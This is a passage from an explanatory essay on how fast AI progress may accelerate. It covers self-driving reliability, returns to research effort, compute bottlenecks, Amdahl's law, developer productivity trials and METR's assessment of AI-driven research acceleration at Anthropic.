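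He now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer and, in his experience, takes about the same amount of work. Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

By the figure Patel used, a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. To match that, a self-driving car that makes one every 100 miles must become 4,000 times as reliable, or about 3.6 nines better. At Tesla's pace, this would take six to nine years after a demonstration that already looked good.

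Equal work for each added nine of reliability is less demanding than Muth's random search, where every tenfold improvement takes ten times as many attempts. But the amount of testing cannot stay equal, because when failures become ten times rarer, cars have to drive ten times as far to run into the same number of them. The nines can arrive at a steady pace only if testing grows enormously, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limited this growth. Each version of the car collected data for the next, much as AlphaZero did by playing itself, but nobody could responsibly put a hundred times as many unproven cars on the road, and the process took more than two decades.

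Waymo has expanded quickly since it got past that stage. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, when it had about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. It was then operating in ten American cities, seven of which it had entered within the previous year. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service area across five areas within a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

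Even so, the work is unfinished. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a record for the state, but that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Karpathy would not call self-driving finished until people no longer need a driving licence. He also suspects that remote staff help the cars more than passengers realise, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

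Patel doubted that other uses of AI would take as long as self-driving. Developers of driverless cars spent much of their time getting a computer to recognise what it saw and react sensibly to something new, such as a person waving cars down the road. Models now start with much of that ability, so putting one into a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Waymo's record since 2025 suggests that launching in a new city takes far less time than launching in the first. Karpathy was not convinced that models have as much of this general ability as Patel supposed. He added that mistakes in serious software can do as much harm as mistakes on the road, for instance by exposing millions of people's personal data.

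### Whether AI has to learn on the job

Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work will be like driving. Narayanan writes in his slides, "Learning from the internet is over." AI has to learn the rest by doing real tasks, and where errors can do serious harm, people will allow it to do only a few at first. It then has to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because companies guard their data and much of their knowledge is unwritten. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which no society should allow AI developers to scale up rapidly. These limits are another reason for their forecast of decades, and they would apply however fast the laboratories work.

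One way around all this would be to train models on games, code and simulated tasks. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if those skills carried over to messier work. Narayanan concedes that such broad generalisation, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He would also be impressed if a small team built an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. In their 2025 conversation, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

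Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the more ambitious version of Cotra's argument, in which an AI that became superhuman at programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disputes this. It argues that an AI that improved itself in an isolated data centre would be optimising for test scores, and could seem close to superintelligence even though its gains didn't carry over to the outside world.

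Large numbers of users could shorten the loop too. Waymo needed years to reach half a million rides a week, while a chatbot company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that people who have access to a model don't necessarily use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. This does suggest that habits change slowly, but 1 per cent of several hundred million people is still several million, enough to find common faults. The harder problem is that users often cannot tell whether an answer was right. Somebody who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot may find out in court two years later, and the company may never hear of it.

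How much this slows a timeline depends on which milestone the forecaster is predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform professionals even in occupations where mistakes take years to surface. The automated coder only has to be indispensable inside an AI company, where the developer is also the customer, tests run in minutes, and the people who notice a fault can start fixing it the same day. Cotra worries that companies will get most of the way to a general system through such internal use and simulated practice, before slow industries have given them any feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

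## Whether each further round brings less progress

If a forecaster times a company's last few rounds and expects the next few to bring as much progress, they are assuming that the remaining improvements are as easy to find as the earlier ones. Growth economists, who study why economies get richer over the long run, have a standard equation for testing that assumption.

### The idea production function

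The equation gives the speed at which a technology improves when people do research on it:

*growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)*

*A* is the level of the technology, for example how much useful work a program does with a given amount of computing. *S* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that depends on the units. Economists call this equation an idea production function. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces this version to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

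The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because some of the new researchers repeat work others are already doing. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

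Now suppose that research input grows steadily and that the technology has settled into steady growth as well. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But *S^λ* grows at λ times the growth rate of *S*, while *A^(−β)* shrinks at β times the growth rate of *A*. For these to cancel,

*growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S*

The ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If the returns are 0.5 and research input quadruples every year, input doubles twice a year and efficiency doubles once. If input doubled each year instead, efficiency would grow by 41 per cent a year. The random-search models fit the same equation, with returns of 1/(γd).

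As in those models, progress slows once the research input stops growing, and it slows more when returns are lower. If no effort is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as long as the one before with returns of 0.5, and about 1.4 times as long with returns of 2. Returns above 1 matter most once AI does much of the research, because each gain in efficiency then adds to the research input.

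### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. They found that maintaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much. They report the same pattern in every case they studied. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States.

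An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 22 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so the returns to research effort were roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. For the whole US economy, where ideas also became harder to find, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of the returns works out at about 0.32, according to Erdil and colleagues.

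Some critics object to using exponential growth as the baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat such growth as the rule. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and going from 32 million to 64 million is a much bigger step than going from one to two, so it is no great surprise if it takes 25 times as many researchers (the commentary's figure). This is mostly an objection to the word "harder", and a forecaster still has to know how much extra effort the next doubling will take.

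Bloom and colleagues' measure of research input is a more serious problem. For the US economy, they divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But graduates in 1949 were a different sort of worker from graduates in 2015, and the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average one. Erdil and colleagues also cite Guzey and others (2021), who argue that the findings change under other reasonable measures of input, especially for Moore's law.

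Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to the US data. Productivity and research input had risen together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 yearly observations were worth only about three for telling λ and β apart. At the usual level of statistical confidence, they could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that the number of researchers had no effect. Few people would believe that, but rejecting it requires evidence from outside this data.

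Bloom and colleagues knew that research input was hard to count. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't work out how to add up all the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns in several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used 255 measurements of its playing strength, and measured research input by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. The equation fitted best with a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives returns of 0.83. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency, 55 per cent a year, by the growth of testing, 23 per cent a year, gives 2.4, nearly three times as much, but this method is unreliable here because neither series grew steadily. Testing rose and fell, and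 efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for total progress, and they used the number of people publishing on the subject as the input. Two of these fields, linear programming and SAT solving, are old branches of computing. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and SAT solving checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. With so little data, the estimates depend a good deal on what the researchers assumed beforehand.

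*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects later estimates, including one for language models by Ho and Whitfill (2025), and adds a new one for AI. The last column of the table shows the practical effect of these returns.

| Field | Returns | Range | Efficiency when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | not given | 1.2 times as high |
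| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.8 times |
| AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 2.1 times |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 2.1 times |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 2.7 times |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 3.0 times |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.7 times |
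| SAT solving (Erdil and colleagues) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 12 times |

Software research seems to have higher returns than research in the economy as a whole, though most of the estimated ranges include 1. The ranges also leave out part of the uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its measure of research input were correct. Tadepalli divides the growth of AI efficiency by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, whose numbers have grown about 2.4-fold each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that figure would raise the returns from 1.07 to more than 4. Either choice is defensible, since the leading companies do much of the important work but also use ideas that other people publish.

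### How fast AI algorithms have improved

The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results from about 230 models to estimate how much better algorithms had become. By that method, the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli combines this estimate with three others. Dividing each by the growth in staff at the leading companies shows how much depends on the choice:

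| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

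Tadepalli gives half the weight to the top row and settles on a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Another estimate from 2025, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, is 3.6-fold a year, with a range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would take almost seven years at about 2-fold a year and about fifteen months at 37-fold.

The bottom row of the table comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had put the gains between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, and the researchers wanted to know which inventions had produced them. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including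 the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements must overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding performance target. Their results imply a 352-fold advantage when extended to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a typical notable model used by 2023 and which was well below the largest training runs of that year. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. If each doubling counts equally, 88 per cent of that gain depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20 per cent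 of total progress to the transformer.

On this account, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas was one idea, the transformer of 2017, becoming more valuable as companies trained larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever larger models becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with the LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero.

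If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a shortage of chips would slow growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. That would be a problem for forecasts of effective compute, which often extend the two trends as if they were independent. The finding would also mean that some of the returns in the earlier table are due to hardware, not researchers.

However, their total rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The experiments did not test improvements in training data, and the period they cover ends in 2023, before the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning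 models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though it made inference more expensive. The claim that scale matters is more secure than the 88 per cent figure, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in scaling 25 per cent larger or smaller.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

So far, *S* has stood for a single input, but AI research uses both labour and chips. Companies may soon use AI to add a great deal of research labour, but it is unclear whether this would help if their stock of chips for experiments did not grow too.

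There are sensible arguments on both sides. More or better researchers can design experiments carefully, drop weak ideas early and learn more from small tests. But somebody eventually has to try a promising method at large scale, and thinking harder does not make that run cheaper.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which shows how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per bus.

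Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

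With people and raw compute as the research inputs, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. A second estimate accounts for the growth of the largest models by assuming that a useful experiment has to be near the size of the models a company is actually building. With people and near-frontier experiments as the inputs, σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make people and experiments almost perfect complements.

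An invented example shows how the same purchases can produce both answers. Suppose researchers' pay stays level, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. This large shift towards the input that became cheaper gives a σ of about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model has meanwhile become ten times as big. An experiment at that scale now costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher. The number of experiments per researcher has fallen by just 40 per cent while their price has risen fivefold, which gives a σ of about 0.3.

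Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

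The estimate based on raw compute rests on better data, but it changes when the calculation includes the size of the largest models, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure. It also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

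### How many years depend on the answer

The value of σ greatly affects a timeline. Suppose ten years of research remain at today's pace, people and experiment compute contribute equally at the start, and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. A company then gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips for experiments. If σ is 2.58, research goes about 4.6 times as fast and the ten years shrink to a little over two. If σ is 0.5, they shrink to five and a half, and if σ is zero, they remain ten.

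With a hundredfold increase in labour, the work takes less than four months if σ is 2.58, but still about five years if σ is 0.5, and adding even more researchers could not bring it below five. In that case the remaining time depends mainly on how quickly the company can get more chips. More chips may not help much either if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because a company that triples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run only as many such experiments as before.

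Limited computing power would hold back progress less if researchers could predict the behaviour of a full-size model from tests a thousandth of its size, because the same chips could then run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at this kind of prediction as fixed, but AI systems doing research might be better at it than people are. However, the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small tests can understate the value of an invention whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold in a small test, but they infer a 352-fold advantage for a typical notable model of 2023. Some inventions might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a company that relied on small tests would reject them.

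Work published in the autumn of 2026 has not narrowed the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Whitfill, Wu and others, treats human labour, experiment compute, training compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. This makes the question clearer, since a company could have plenty of one and too little of another. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Tadepalli found no direct estimate even for the narrower question of how well AI labour substitutes for human labour across research tasks, and borrowed a σ of 0.61 from a model of economic automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

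More years of company accounts would help only a little, because pay, chip prices and model sizes have all been changing at once. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials instead. They could, for instance, give some research teams more compute than others and compare their progress.

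## How AI assistance changes the speed of AI research

An AI tool can write in minutes a program that would take a researcher a day, but the researcher may then wait a week for the experiment to finish. How much time the tool saves overall depends on how much of the project was programming. The standard formula for this is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors:

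*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them go ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

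The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which researchers probably won't. If programming becomes much faster while experiments stay slow, researchers can put more programming into each experiment and learn more from it, which would let them exceed the law's limit. They may also use the extra speed for things that were never worth a day of their time, such as a better-looking chart. In that case, the hours they seem to save would overstate the gain.

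### From faster staff to faster progress

Claims about AI and productivity often don't specify what is going faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings, the strictest of which is serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold acceleration if AI is worth as much to it as having every employee work four times as fast, meetings and thinking included. That is worth more than having four times as many employees, who would need to coordinate. It is also worth more than being able to finish last week's tasks four times as fast, since staff choose some of those tasks only because AI makes them easy.

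Redwood Research then estimates what such an acceleration does to AI progress, in two steps. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments, so the speed of algorithmic research is roughly

*(labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45*

If staff work four times as fast and experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic research goes about 2.1 times as fast. Algorithms supply about two-thirds of AI progress in this estimate, and bigger training runs supply the other third, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.8 times as fast.

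| Staff work this many times as fast | Whole project under Amdahl's law, if 80% of the time is affected | Algorithmic research under Redwood's formula | Overall AI progress under Redwood's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 times as fast | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 3.6 times | 3.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 4.8 times | 12.6 times | 8.7 times |

The two rules give nearly the same result at a tenfold labour speed-up but very different results at a hundredfold, because Redwood's formula has no ceiling. Redwood Research trusts its formula only up to about thirtyfold, so the last row shows how much the results differ and is not a forecast. The exponents are also judgements, and Redwood Research considers a weight on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

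On these numbers, doubling overall progress requires speeding up labour by a factor of about 5.3. Redwood Research puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model and said that doubling progress would require roughly ten times that gain, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research doubts this and suspects that Anthropic either uses a very different model of progress or does not take its own fourfold figure literally.

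### Trials with developers

The best way to find out whether AI makes people faster is to randomize when they may use it, as METR did in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

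With AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because the tools were much weaker then and the programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The error in their estimates is more useful, because most of the later evidence comes from asking people how much faster they feel.

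In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), programmers from the first trial who took part again finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

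### What the staff of AI companies say

Anthropic's employees have reported steadily larger productivity gains from AI. *wunan's shortform*, on LessWrong, cites an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain and a mean gain above threefold. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came next. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

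METR gives these answers little weight. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and said its own research had shown that people judge such things badly. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. When Anthropic reported a fourfold figure, Redwood Research guessed that the serial acceleration was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would have given a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

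Estimates of how much AI helps people work depend heavily on what they are asked. In a METR survey from May 2026, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they said it multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that the multiplier for value had been 1.3 in March 2025. METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time, although with different people and a different measure.

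Measuring code output avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this increase and found that under all of them, each researcher's total output more than doubled. For example, in a formula like Redwood's, if code has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code doubles research output. Kwa assumed that a line of code today is as good and as compact as one written before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

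### How much research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research. The share of research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

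The index rises steeply, but it does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude does help with the rest, but the index does not measure how much time that saves. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so if the models misjudged what counts as leading, the index would be wrong too.

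In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, outside researchers Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can take a project from question to finding. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results fit the view that AI speeds up building experiments more than it speeds up judging which ones are worth building.

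### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

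METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement on everything they had seen, including evidence they could not publish.

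The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

Outsiders could not have calculated METR's figure from released models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out a reading that the public models alone allowed, in which the pace jumped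 once with the Mythos generation and otherwise did not change.

### How firm the factor of two is

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Combining many benchmarks into a single score also requires an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Going from 90 to 95 per cent on a test is a small step if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the others, and a large one if they are much harder. Under other assumptions METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

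When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first would weaken the finding. METR also allows that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam similarly attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to the company catching up with the leaders.

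Other errors could be in the opposite direction. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It also saw evidence that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than a model's practical effects.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. Taken literally, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by 20 per cent without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

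The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This makes the 80 per cent figure look less secure, but it does not directly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

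METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of chips for training or experiments, or of better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic kept out

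METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress or its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must take the 80 per cent figure and the reassurance about bottlenecks mostly on trust. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

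Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

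METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, according to Brinsa. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

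A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it only plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

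Cotra's reading depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If progress was unusually slow between those dates, it could now be twice as fast as METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

### Nine-minute tasks

Naam, a technology writer, thinks that benchmarks are a poor guide to research in practice. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' monthly success rates on real tasks inside the company from January to July. Naam argued that month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the results were flat. Google DeepMind then released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

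In his November article, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. He also infers time horizons from the capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The inferred horizons are about six hours for Google and nearly nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the calculated figures.

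Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the system may need only a tenth of that. Removing a factor of ten would still leave OpenAI's gap at more than threefold. The rest may be because a benchmark task needs a clear instruction and an answer that a computer can grade, and much research has neither.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, and task lengths doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by only about twenty months. Naam accepts this reasoning but replies that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80 per cent task length grew much more slowly from June to October than either the original *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart had predicted.

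Slow growth in these data could partly reflect researchers giving models harder tasks as the models improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length can then stay flat even though the models are better. Four or five months is also a short period for comparing growth rates.

Naam's figures and METR's can also both be right. Suppose a researcher splits a job into thirty short tasks and AI gets 80 per cent of them right. Working alone, the AI would get all thirty right about once in 800 attempts. If the researcher corrects the six or so failures as they come up, the job could still take a fraction of the time it used to. METR found that most of the acceleration came from this sort of assistance. Naam's data are a stronger objection to forecasts of the superhuman AI researcher, which has to work without anyone correcting it. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

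### Whether the acceleration can continue

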